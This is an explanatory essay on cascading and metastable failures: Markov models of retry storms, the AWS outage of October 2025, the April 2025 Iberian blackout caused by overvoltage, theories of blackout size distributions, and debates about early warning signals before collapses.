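A Markov chain is a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Alvaro and colleagues describe the server's state by two numbers, how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting for a retry. For each state, the model gives the rate of every possible change, such as a new arrival, a completed request, a retry or a client giving up for good.

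The model depends mainly on the chance that a newly arrived request will time out. The server completes about 90 requests in 9 seconds, give or take ten or so. By the model's formula, about one request in six times out when the queue is 80 long, half do at 90, and nearly nine in ten do at 100. An arrow drawn from each state shows the average direction of change. Short queues tend to empty, but beyond a certain length queues tend to fill up and retries increase. That length is approximate, and the paper puts it at about 65 in one place and about 100 in another.

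The map takes milliseconds to draw, so an engineer can try thousands of configurations. With the other settings fixed, the example system can get stuck when new requests arrive at 9 to 10.5 per second. At lower rates it recovers, and at higher rates the queue fills up even without a spike. The system can also get stuck when the timeout is between 5 and 10 seconds. The upper limit is 10 seconds because a full queue of 100 takes that long to clear, so a client with a longer timeout gets its answer in time.

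Alvaro and colleagues also use the model to predict how long recovery will take. They calculate the average time for a full queue to become short again by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state. This becomes numerically unreliable near the metastable range, so they also use the eigenvalues of the matrix of rates, which describe how quickly the starting state stops affecting the system. One eigenvalue is always zero. If another is very close to zero, the system has two states that it rarely leaves, and one divided by that eigenvalue is roughly the time it takes to move between them. Recovery is certain eventually, but it may take an impractically long time. For a pair of connected servers modelled on an industrial service, the calculated settling time was 10 million seconds, or almost four months.

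The raw model's predictions differed noticeably from the simulation's. To correct this, the researchers ran 100 simulations starting from an empty queue and 100 from a full one, then adjusted the model until its average path matched theirs. The adjusted model uses a timeout of 10.54 seconds, although the clients actually wait 9. Its predictions then closely matched the simulation's, which is decent evidence that the model can replace the slower simulation. It is weaker evidence about real outages, because the published tests use the simulation as the ground truth.

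In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) had already tried a longer chain of checks, moving from the Markov model to a simulation, then to an emulator running on AWS's own infrastructure, and finally to stress tests of the real service. In their example, a server that can handle 10 requests a second normally receives 5, and clients that get no response within 5 seconds retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the simulated service recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests but not if it could hold 150. A full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, so hardly any requests time out. A designer could prevent this failure by changing one number, the queue's maximum length, just as B's designer could in the earlier trading example.

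The emulator reproduced the failure with the longer queue, although retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues had not yet found out why. They also concede that the models have little practical value for service operators until a test on the actual system confirms them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS entries automatically. One program, the DNS Planner, writes a plan for which machines should receive traffic, and another, the DNS Enactor, puts the plan into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

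Late on 19 October, Pacific time, this happened:

- One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and began applying it. It then ran into unusually long delays.
- Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these everywhere and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
- The slow Enactor now reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check was out of date.
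- The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then the one in use. DynamoDB's main entry lost all its addresses, and the inconsistency stopped every Enactor from applying another plan.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 p.m. AWS attributes the failure to a latent race condition, a hidden defect that appears only when programs finish in a particular order. The defect required two of the redundant Enactors to appear, which fits Perrow's warning that safeguards add new interactions. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the entries by 2:25.

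So far, no loop was sustaining the failure. The entry stayed empty because no program could correct it, and service returned when people corrected it. The metastable failure came next, in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with the server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired for two and a half hours. AWS couldn't start a virtual server on a machine without a lease, but virtual servers that were already running kept running.

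When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The loop is much like the one in the retry storm, except that AWS's own software was sending the retries.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers tried several remedies cautiously because a wrong move could have made things worse. At 4:14 a.m. they limited how much incoming work the system would accept and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again.

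The backlog then delayed another program, which had to send network settings to each new virtual server. Some new servers therefore went into use before they could communicate properly. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, repeatedly removed these servers when they failed automatic health checks and then put them back. The extra work slowed down the checks, which led the system to take whole groups of working machines out of service. At 9:36 engineers switched off this automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

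Nearly twelve of the outage's fourteen and a half hours came after the DNS repair. The lease loop lasted about three hours, and most of the rest came from the backlog, the health-check problem and the gradual lifting of the throttles. Engineers found the trigger in only fifty minutes, but after repairing it they took almost two hours to decide how to treat the loop.

AWS's planned changes suggest what it hadn't prepared for. They include a test of the lease recovery process, throttling based on queue length, and a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. AWS also switched off the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. None of this needed new theory, since engineers had been describing retry storms for years and, five months before the outage, AWS employees had published a method for finding them. But it seems nobody had asked what would happen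 if every lease needed renewing at once.

### Stabilising parts that destabilise each other

Most of this work treats a metastable failure as an overload that sustains itself. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this describes the symptoms but not the cause. In their account, each part of the system responds to a shock by moving back toward its normal state, and this response pushes another part further from normal.

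Farahbakhsh and colleagues give each part of a system a number that measures its distance from normal. For a server, this could be the amount of work beyond what it can do in one step. A part counts as stabilising if its own actions never raise its number, and the number falls to zero when its surroundings behave normally. A metastable fault is a loop of such parts in which each can raise the next one's number, or at least keep it from falling. A metastable failure occurs only if the destabilising actions keep happening before the stabilising ones can finish. They prove that, under their assumptions, a system with no such loop can't have a metastable failure. A system with such a loop may still be safe, depending on the order of these actions.

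That suggests changing the order in which the server answers requests. In a retry storm, it could keep new requests and retries in separate queues and answer the new ones first. Those clients would get their answers in time and stop adding retries, so the server could work through the rest. Clients could also wait longer after each failed attempt. Unlike throttling, either change lets the service recover without turning customers away, but engineers have to make it before an outage.

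A failure at a large commercial gaming company looked different from a retry storm. A manager program kept a minimum number of servers active, and each active server sent it a regular signal called a heartbeat. If a heartbeat didn't arrive, the manager treated the server as crashed, put it to sleep and woke an idle one. When several servers crashed, the others took on their work and became too busy to send heartbeats. The manager put these busy servers to sleep, which took effect almost at once, but their replacements took much longer to wake. When the replacements started, there were too few of them to keep up, so they missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines had recovered.

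The remedy is to delay the sleep command by more than the time a server needs to wake up plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. If, hypothetically, waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a heartbeat, it should wait more than 70 seconds before putting a silent server to sleep. By then the replacements are running, and the overload that silenced the old servers has ended. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this works in a simplified version of the system, where the overload ends as soon as enough servers are active. They call their method "a modest first step" towards use in production software.

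They also criticise the Markov approach for leaving out history. A queue of 100 new requests is as long as a queue of 100 outdated copies, but answering the outdated copies mostly doesn't help clients. The objection seems right in principle. Alvaro's group can reply that counting the requests waiting for a retry captures part of that history, and that calibration corrects some of the remaining error. Nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same real outages, so it's hard to tell how much the missing history matters in practice.

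### How much an operator can predict

When Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in 2021, they wrote that metastable failures were much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Susceptibility has since become easier to predict. An engineer who knows the queue limit, the timeout and the retry rule can now work out which settings allow a simple service to get stuck, and can check the answer with a stress test. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) also sketches a simple way to predict whether a given system has metastable states. The operator of a cloud service is better placed to do this than either investment firm in the trading example, because it can read and change its own programs' rules.

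There has been little comparable progress on timing. The models take the spike as given, and Isaacs and colleagues listed accurate trigger prediction as future work. The calibrated model gives recovery times, but only for small systems. AWS researchers say models of three servers or fewer have been enough to reproduce many of the problems they study. But the October outage spread through the directory, database, leases, network settings and load balancers. Separate small models might have caught the lease loop, but probably not the whole sequence.

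Four of the six people behind the Markov model worked for AWS at least part of the time, which gave them access to real services and to the engineers who run them. But their most encouraging claims, such as finding and reproducing problems within hours instead of weeks, therefore rest on internal experience that outsiders can't check. A list of services that the models marked as vulnerable, dated before any outage and compared with what happened later, would be much stronger evidence.

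A model also includes only the connections that someone thought to put in it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a server that overheated when the air conditioning failed. A temperature control program put the server to sleep, but the program that distributed work treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more, so it kept overheating. Few designers of work-distribution software would think to include room temperature in a model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by proving that a system recovers from a class of shocks, whichever loop is involved, and their repair to the manager program doesn't require the designer to know that busy servers miss heartbeats. But they designed the repair after reading the company's internal report on the failure.

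## How protective equipment spreads a power blackout

Like the load balancers in the AWS outage, the protective equipment on a power grid can take working parts out of service. Relays disconnect a generator or a line when conditions might damage it, and each disconnection changes the conditions for the equipment that remains. On 28 April 2025 a chain of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in about ninety seconds. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports lost demand of 25,638 megawatts (MW) in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring power took twelve hours in Portugal and sixteen in Spain.

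A 49-member panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, conducted the official investigation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over twenty years, and the first that spread through excessive voltage. Engineers from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* also lists as a member an expert from Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid and whose decisions the panel had to examine.

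### Voltage, frequency and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), but voltage varies from place to place, and a voltage problem can stay within one province. Frequency is the number of full back-and-forth cycles the current makes each second, normally 50 in Europe, and it is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid. When customers use more power than the generators supply, the generators' heavy rotors slow down and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

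Reactive power, measured in megavars, is energy that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment in each cycle without doing useful work. By convention, engineers say that capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. Producing it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

A long power line both produces and absorbs reactive power, as the power engineer Janusz Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*. The amount it produces stays nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. The line therefore lowers the voltage when heavily used and raises the voltage when lightly used.

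Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power smoothly and automatically. Grid operators also have shunt reactors, large coils that absorb a fixed block of reactive power when connected. In Spain, staff connected them by hand. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means a plant absorbs reactive power in proportion to its output, regardless of the voltage. At a typical setting, a plant absorbs about 20 megavars for every 100 MW it generates. If it suddenly generates less, it absorbs less, and the voltage rises.

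Suppose three solar plants in one province each absorb 100 megavars, and each loss of 100 megavars of absorption raises the local voltage by 3 kV. The plants' relays disconnect them at 435, 437 and 440 kV. The voltage is 433 kV when a fourth plant cuts its output and absorbs 100 megavars less.

- The voltage rises to 436 kV, and the first plant disconnects.
- That takes the voltage to 439 kV, and the second plant disconnects.
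- At 442 kV the third plant disconnects too, and the voltage reaches 445 kV.

If the voltage had started at 431 kV, it would have stopped at 434 kV and all three plants would have kept running. Even though each relay protects its own plant correctly, the loop continues as long as each disconnection raises the voltage past the next relay's limit, much as each sale by program A moved the price past program B's threshold.

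### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

At 12:03 on 28 April, voltage and power flows in Spain and Portugal began to swing up and down about 0.63 times a second, and continued for about five minutes. Bialek attributes the swings to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. The Spanish government's summary, which WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* gives in English, also reports a smaller repeat at 12:16. A slower oscillation followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. Engineers have long known about this slower kind, and the Spanish and French operators had an agreed protocol for it.

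Such swings are worse when the links between regions are weak or heavily used, so the operators reconnected ten 400 kV lines and reduced exports to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the oscillations.

All of these steps raised the voltage. If a second identical line takes half the current from the first, each absorbs a quarter of the reactive power that the first absorbed alone, so together they absorb half as much. The two lines also produce twice as much reactive power as one. Sending less power to France reduced the current in lines across Spain, which also raised the voltage.

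The panel concluded that the measures damped the oscillations and that the voltage, though higher, stayed within its permitted range. The American research institute EPRI is more critical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It argues that the oscillations kept returning because the operators did not address their cause. It also suggests that hydroelectric plants with suitable stabilisers could have damped them more effectively, and asks why nobody started those plants. EPRI wrote the review before the final report. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it, and both have an interest in showing that the grid operator made mistakes. The panel and EPRI seem to be answering different questions, however, since an action can stop one oscillation without making the next one less likely.

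### The last ninety seconds

Voltages began rising quickly at about 12:32. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since revised to draw on the panel's final report, traces the changes in reactive power. Over 48 seconds, large renewable plants with a fixed power factor cut their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed roughly 100 megavars less reactive power. Smaller wind and solar plants and some rooftop panels also dropped out before the large disconnections began.

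| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |

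The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars, so their loss raised the voltage more than the earlier 500 MW reduction had. According to the panel's slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), only the direct-current link to France was still running after 12:33:21, and it stopped exporting three seconds later.

At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to decide on and carry out each switching operation manually, so they could not connect the rest in time. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that responds automatically could have limited the voltage rise. The conventional power stations could have done so, but there were few of them, and some provided less voltage control than the rules required.

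The Granada relay operated when the voltage on the 400 kV side of its transformer was 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. A transformer has a different voltage on each side, so the voltage on the plant's side can reach the relay's limit while the grid's side looks normal. Even on the grid's side, the rules let generators disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, as Meyer-Tien points out in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. A plant could therefore disconnect at a voltage that the operator was still allowed to maintain.

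The voltage rose after each loss of generation and more plants then disconnected, so the general feedback loop is well supported. However, many of the individual disconnections still have no established cause. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, instruments recorded 435.4 kV at one of the two Badajoz substations when it disconnected, but the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. Bialek attributes much of the uncertainty to poor data about small plants.

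### Why load shedding could not stop it

Automatic load shedding disconnects groups of customers when the frequency falls below set levels, to reduce demand to what the remaining generators can supply. By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation and the frequency was falling, so the equipment began disconnecting pumps and then ordinary customers. *Spain's Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control*, a 2025 news account of an earlier investigation, reports that all six stages of load shedding operated in less than 1.5 seconds.

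Load shedding raised the voltage because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and their demand had kept current flowing in the lines. In the example of the three solar plants, the voltage ended at 445 kV, so a fourth plant with a limit of 447 kV would still be running. If load shedding removes another 100 megavars of absorption, the voltage reaches 448 kV and the fourth plant disconnects. The frequency then falls further, which triggers the next stage of load shedding.

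ENTSO-E's summary reports that load shedding was "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature". According to Albustami and Taha, the full report found that load shedding operated correctly at the transmission level, and that overvoltages were widespread before and during it. They also list the disconnection of pumps and customers among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. Bialek goes further and says that load shedding led more generators to disconnect. EPRI says the same of grids with poor voltage control in general, but not of Spain specifically.

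So load shedding probably made the overvoltage worse, but none of these accounts estimates by how much. Load shedding began at about the time the Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, after three large losses of generation, so it more likely hastened the collapse than caused it. Keeping every customer connected wouldn't have solved the problem either, because there was also a shortage of power. By then, each available response to the shortage worsened the overvoltage, and vice versa.

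### What the operators could have foreseen

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, describes the conditions in which voltage rose as challenging but says they "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Transmission lines are often lightly used on sunny spring days because solar panels supply local demand. The final report, as quoted by UKERC, rejects the popular rival explanation that the grid had too little inertia, which comes from heavy rotors and slows changes in frequency. It says Iberia would still have fallen out of step with much more inertia.

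There were warning signs that morning too. Only ten conventional plants were providing automatic voltage control, few of them in the south, and according to EPRI the number of scheduled units was the lowest of the year. One plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided, after security checks in the morning, that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. At around 10:30, high voltage caused some large customers' equipment to disconnect.

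EPRI also reviewed recordings, supplied by Endesa, in which Red Eléctrica's operators discuss the shortage of voltage control in the south. They say the market's order of dispatch, which favours the cheapest plants, is an obstacle to getting more voltage control. Staff had carried out more than a hundred manual switching operations by the end of the morning. EPRI argues that so many operations can make it harder for operators to understand what is going on, and that the operators had become used to voltages outside the normal range.

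The operators therefore had good reason to think the grid was prone to voltage trouble. To prevent it, they could have started more plants or kept a wider margin below the limit, even without knowing when the trouble would begin. It is less clear that they could have predicted a cascade. Standard security checks calculate the voltages on the transmission grid after it loses one piece of equipment and settles. They leave out the limits of relays inside power plants. Some of those limits did not follow the rules, and many were in substations owned by other companies.

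The official incident scale would not have helped, because it counts a violation only after 30 seconds and the Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for only 16, according to the final report's discussion of the scale, reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). None of the earlier oscillations counted as a violation either.

According to Bialek, renewable plants in Portugal had to help control the voltage, and the country had no voltage problem of its own before the Spanish collapse brought its grid down. This is decent evidence that the Spanish rules mattered, though the two grids differ in other ways, such as Portugal's lower voltage limit of 420 kV.

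Spain's voltage-control procedure dated from 2000. Red Eléctrica accuses the energy regulator, the CNMC, of failing to update it in time. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that the regulator denies this and says the existing tools were sufficient. The CNMC approved a new version of the procedure soon after the blackout.

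The regulator has also opened dozens of cases against power companies and Red Eléctrica for suspected breaches. By December 2026 it had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). It maintains that the blackout had many causes and that the alleged breaches don't by themselves make any company responsible for it (González, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, 2026).

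The Iberian blackout is a less pure case of emergent failure than the two trading programs because some parts of the grid did not work as required. But correcting any single plant would probably not have prevented the blackout, because plants that followed the rules could also contribute to the feedback loop. Spain is unlikely to be the last case. ENTSO-E has also attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

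### How often large blackouts happen

Most research on cascading blackouts concerns overloaded lines. When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. The North American blackout of 2003 spread this way.

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004) examined fifteen years of North American records in *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts*. Large blackouts were rarer than small ones, but much more common than if sizes had clustered around an average. The distribution had a heavy tail that roughly followed a power law. In one simple power law, blackouts at least ten times as large happen a tenth as often. If sizes followed an exponential distribution instead, blackouts of at least ten times the average size would be about 8,000 times rarer than those of at least the average size.

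Under the simple power law, if harm is proportional to the number of customers affected, blackouts affecting 10,000 to 100,000 customers do as much total harm over the long run as those affecting 100,000 to a million, which matters when deciding which blackouts to prevent. The power law also means that we can learn little about the risk of a very large blackout from a few decades without one.

Carreras and his colleagues suggested that power grids are self-organised critical systems. The usual illustration is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time. The slope steepens until sand starts to slide, and from then on new grains set off slides of every size. Without anyone setting the slope, the added sand and the slides keep it close to the point where large slides become possible.

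### The OPA model

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, Vickie Lynch and David Newman built a model called OPA to show how a grid could reach a similar state. The model runs on two timescales.

Within a single day, one or more lines fail at random. The model then calculates how the generators can meet demand most cheaply, cutting off customers only when necessary. Each line at its limit may then fail, with a set probability. If any do, the model repeats the calculation. The cascade ends when no more lines fail.

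In the model, demand grows slightly each day over months and years. After a blackout, engineers increase the capacity of the lines involved, and they add generators when spare capacity runs low. Growth moves the grid closer to its limits until upgrades restore some margin, so the grid settles near a critical point, a level of demand at which the risk of a large cascade starts to rise steeply. Blackout sizes then follow a heavy-tailed distribution, although nobody has tuned the model to the critical point.

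*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007) warned that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely. If operators get better at keeping the grid running when only a few lines are overloaded, there are fewer small blackouts to prompt upgrades, while demand keeps growing. By the time a cascade gets past the operators, many lines have little spare capacity, so the cascade spreads further.

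The argument depends on small blackouts prompting investment. If engineers strengthen the grid based on forecasts, or if a regulator requires a certain margin whether or not there has been a blackout, preventing small blackouts need not make large ones more likely. The method of prevention also matters. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) added daily variations in demand to the OPA model and let customers' equipment adjust its consumption. These adjustments reduced the number of blackouts without making large ones more likely.

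### Objections to self-organised criticality

A heavy tail is weak evidence for this explanation, since other processes also produce one. Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed highly optimised tolerance, in which designers protect a system well against the failures they expect but leave it fragile to others. Blackout sizes can then follow a power law because of these design choices, without a critical point. Both explanations involve deliberate improvements to the grid, which makes them hard to tell apart using blackout sizes alone.

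Blackout sizes may not even follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found a power law plausible for American blackouts but could not rule out other heavy-tailed distributions. Very large blackouts are rare, so the data contain few of them.

*Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examined the timing of blackouts in nineteen years of North American data. The intervals between blackouts did not follow the pattern that earlier work had reported, and the number of blackouts varied with the season. The paper concludes that the sandpile is a doubtful model of a power grid. This objection is stronger against the literal sandpile than against OPA, which could accommodate seasons because its creators' argument only requires demand and investment to counteract each other over many years.

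In some simulations, most cascades either stop almost at once or take down a large part of the grid, so blackout sizes don't follow a power law. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) found that similar models can produce either this pattern or a power law, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and on the rule for which overloaded lines fail first. Relay settings may therefore influence the whole distribution of blackout sizes, even though each setting is meant to protect only one line.

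The evidence supports treating very large blackouts as a normal part of the risk. It is plausible but unproven that real grids organise themselves towards a critical point, and that preventing small blackouts has made large ones more common on some grids. Testing the second idea would take decades of comparable records from grids that handled small failures differently.

### The small vulnerable set

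Even if a grid is near a critical point, the lines vulnerable to cascades may be only a small part of it. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2017), Yang, Nishikawa and Motter simulated cascades on a detailed model of the North American grid under many different operating conditions. In each run they disconnected a few lines and recorded which others then failed. The lines that failed in at least one of the conditions were a small part of the network, mostly in central positions. Large cascades were disproportionately likely when the initial failures were close to this set.

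A companion paper, *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017), showed that lines also tend to fail in groups, sometimes surprisingly large ones. An engineer who treated each line's risk as independent would therefore misjudge how large cascades can get. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2014) looked for the most important links between one failure and the next on a small test grid. It suggests weakening those links, for example by temporarily blocking particular relays so that a line stays connected through a brief overload, although this increases the risk of damage to that line.

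These results are compatible with OPA, because Yang and colleagues describe where a grid is weak under given conditions, while OPA describes how those weak places change over decades. If engineers strengthened the vulnerable lines, OPA suggests that growing demand would eventually make other lines vulnerable. The practical disagreement is about whether an operator can keep up by repeating the analysis every few years. That seems feasible for a company that owns the lines and has a good model of them, but nobody has shown that it reduces large blackouts on a real grid.

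Neither body of research would have predicted the Iberian blackout. OPA calculates active power flows and assumes a constant voltage. In its simulations, lightly used lines are safe, but in Spain they helped raise the voltage.

Albustami and Taha's method is a closer equivalent of the vulnerable-set analysis for overvoltage. For each possible event, such as a plant cutting its output or an operator connecting a line, it predicts the voltage at every overvoltage relay before slower controls can respond. It then lists the relays that would operate and searches for the cheapest fast change in reactive power that would keep them from operating. They tested it against detailed simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism. Within the period it covers, the method flagged every event that led to a further disconnection and never classified a plant as safe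 that then disconnected.

An operator using such a tool on the morning of 28 April might have noticed that reconnecting lines was using up the margin at plants in the south-west. But the test was a simulation in which the researchers had the grid model and could choose what data to withhold. When a relay's setting is missing, the method can only mark the plant as not confirmed safe, and in Spain many of the missing settings belonged to companies other than the grid operator.

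## Whether warning signals precede a collapse

Spain's grid operators had signs of voltage trouble on the morning of 28 April 2025, but no reason to expect a collapse at 12:32 in particular. An early warning signal is a statistic that is supposed to change before a collapse begins. With a reliable one, insiders could tell when a collapse was coming, which they usually can't. Researchers disagree about whether the largest failures can have such a signal, partly because records of blackouts and market crashes show heavy-tailed distributions.

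### Power laws and dragon-kings

Under the simple power law described earlier, one in ten of the blackouts that reach 10,000 customers goes on to reach 100,000, and one in ten of those reaches a million. The chance of growing tenfold is the same at every size, so a cascade's current size doesn't help predict whether it is about to stop. The physicist Per Bak, who helped develop the theory of self-organised criticality, concluded from this that a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop, and that nothing beforehand distinguishes it from the others.

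Didier Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, accepts this for most events but not for all. He calls events that are too large for the distribution that fits the rest "dragon-kings", and argues that they come from an amplifying mechanism that operates only at special times. If the mechanism takes time to build up, someone might detect it. He illustrates the idea with a market that falls 10% on each of three successive days. A 10% fall on the Nasdaq happens about once in a thousand trading days, so if the days were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years. Crashes of that size are much more common. Sornette infers that during a crash each loss makes the next one more likely, as in a sustaining loop.

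Sornette's best evidence for prediction comes from tests on about 50 pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets, which he describes in an earlier paper, *Predictability of catastrophic events*. As engineers raised the load, sensors picked up the sound of small cracks forming. His method estimated the breaking load to within a few percent, using recordings that stopped 20% short of it. This is his own account, but he reports that the manufacturer adopted the method as a routine test. The tests were a favourable case for prediction, since the load rose steadily and the engineers could test dozens of similar tanks.

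Sornette also proposes as a general rule that systems whose parts are weakly coupled, or very different from one another, should produce a plain power law, while strong coupling among similar parts should add a group of outsized events, the dragon-kings. An experiment on rats supports the part about coupling. Low doses of a convulsant drug produced seizures whose energies followed a power law, while high doses, which strengthen the coupling between neurons, added a cluster of unusually large seizures.

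But in his models of rupture, a material that is too uniform breaks with almost no precursors, because few small cracks form first. So the similarity between parts that makes a dragon-king more likely may also remove its warning signs. The two results come from different models and don't strictly conflict, but they are worrying for automated systems, where many firms may run similar programs with similar limits. If every program in a market sells after a 5% fall, trading may look calm until prices have fallen by 5%.

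Bak's conclusion also goes further than a power law can support. In the example of the two trading programs, the fall ended when both firms ran out of shares. If firms' holdings followed a power law, the sizes of such crashes could follow one too. Someone who could see the holdings could then work out how large the next crash would be, even though a list of past crashes wouldn't show it. A power law therefore limits prediction from the sizes of past events, but not necessarily prediction from the present state of the system.

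### Looking for dragon-kings in market data

In *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns*, Filimonov and Sornette (2014) examined futures on 20 share indices from 2005 to 2011. They measured each run of falling prices from its high to its low, ignoring small rebounds, and scaled it by the market's recent volatility. They then fitted a power law to the large falls and tested whether the largest were bigger than it would predict. The fall of 6 May 2010 was bigger than predicted in all three American contracts they studied. In the E-mini S&P 500, it was about 133 times the typical 30-second price movement.

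The test flagged eleven falls on only three days. Three were on 6 May 2010. Two were on 27 December 2010, when a sudden fall in German futures spread to French ones without any news to explain it. The other six were on 7 July 2005, when bombs went off in London. More than half of the flagged falls therefore had an outside cause that no statistic of earlier trading could have revealed, so an event can be too large for the power law without having precursors.

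The statistical results also depend on which version of a test is used. When Filimonov and Sornette pooled the 20 markets, one version of their test flagged up to 400 falls and a stricter version flagged none. They attributed this to weaknesses in both versions and used another test, which required them to pick the candidate events by eye.

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, had already raised the same general objection to Sornette's earlier results. They fitted a curve to their full set of 1,543 falls in the Nasdaq index between 1971 and 2000, as Sornette and a colleague had done, and nearly all of the largest tenth looked like outliers. So many outliers suggest that the curve fits badly. When they fitted the curve only to the large falls, leaving out the top 1%, even the most extreme falls no longer looked like outliers. Filimonov and Sornette's later study also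 fitted only the tail, which answers part of the objection, but whether an event counts as a dragon-king still depends on the distribution chosen for comparison.

*Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (Turiel and Aste, 2021) offers newer evidence for the avalanche view. Turiel and Aste divided trading in Apple shares from January 2017 to September 2020 into one-minute intervals and compared the volume traded in minutes with an abnormal price jump to the volume in other minutes. Volume had a much heavier tail in the jump minutes, so heavy that its variance would be infinite if the pattern continued to ever larger volumes, whereas the variance in other minutes was finite. They interpret the jumps as avalanches driven by hot-potato trading like that of 6 May 2010.

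The data cover only one stock, and a heavy tail doesn't identify the mechanism here, just as it doesn't for blackouts. Turiel and Aste also conclude that minutes with jumps and ordinary minutes come from different processes, which is closer to Sornette's position than to Bak's. Their study can't settle whether a crash is predictable, because it measures volume during the jumps, not before them.

### Critical slowing down

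Some collapses should give a warning for a simpler reason, which is that a system close to a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances. Theorists call this critical slowing down, and it doesn't depend on the distribution of collapse sizes.

Let x be a system's distance from its normal state, measured at regular intervals. Between one measurement and the next, the system recovers partly, so that a fraction a of the deviation remains, and a new random shock arrives:

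x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

If a is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone by the next measurement. As a approaches 1, disturbances hardly fade, and above 1 they grow. Let s² be the variance of the shocks. Each new shock is independent of the current deviation, so their variances add, and the variance of x at the next step is a² times its present variance plus s². Once the system has settled into a steady pattern, the variance V is the same at every step. Then V = a²V + s², which gives

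V = s²/(1 − a²)

| a | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 1.33 s² |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 5.26 s² |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 50.3 s² |

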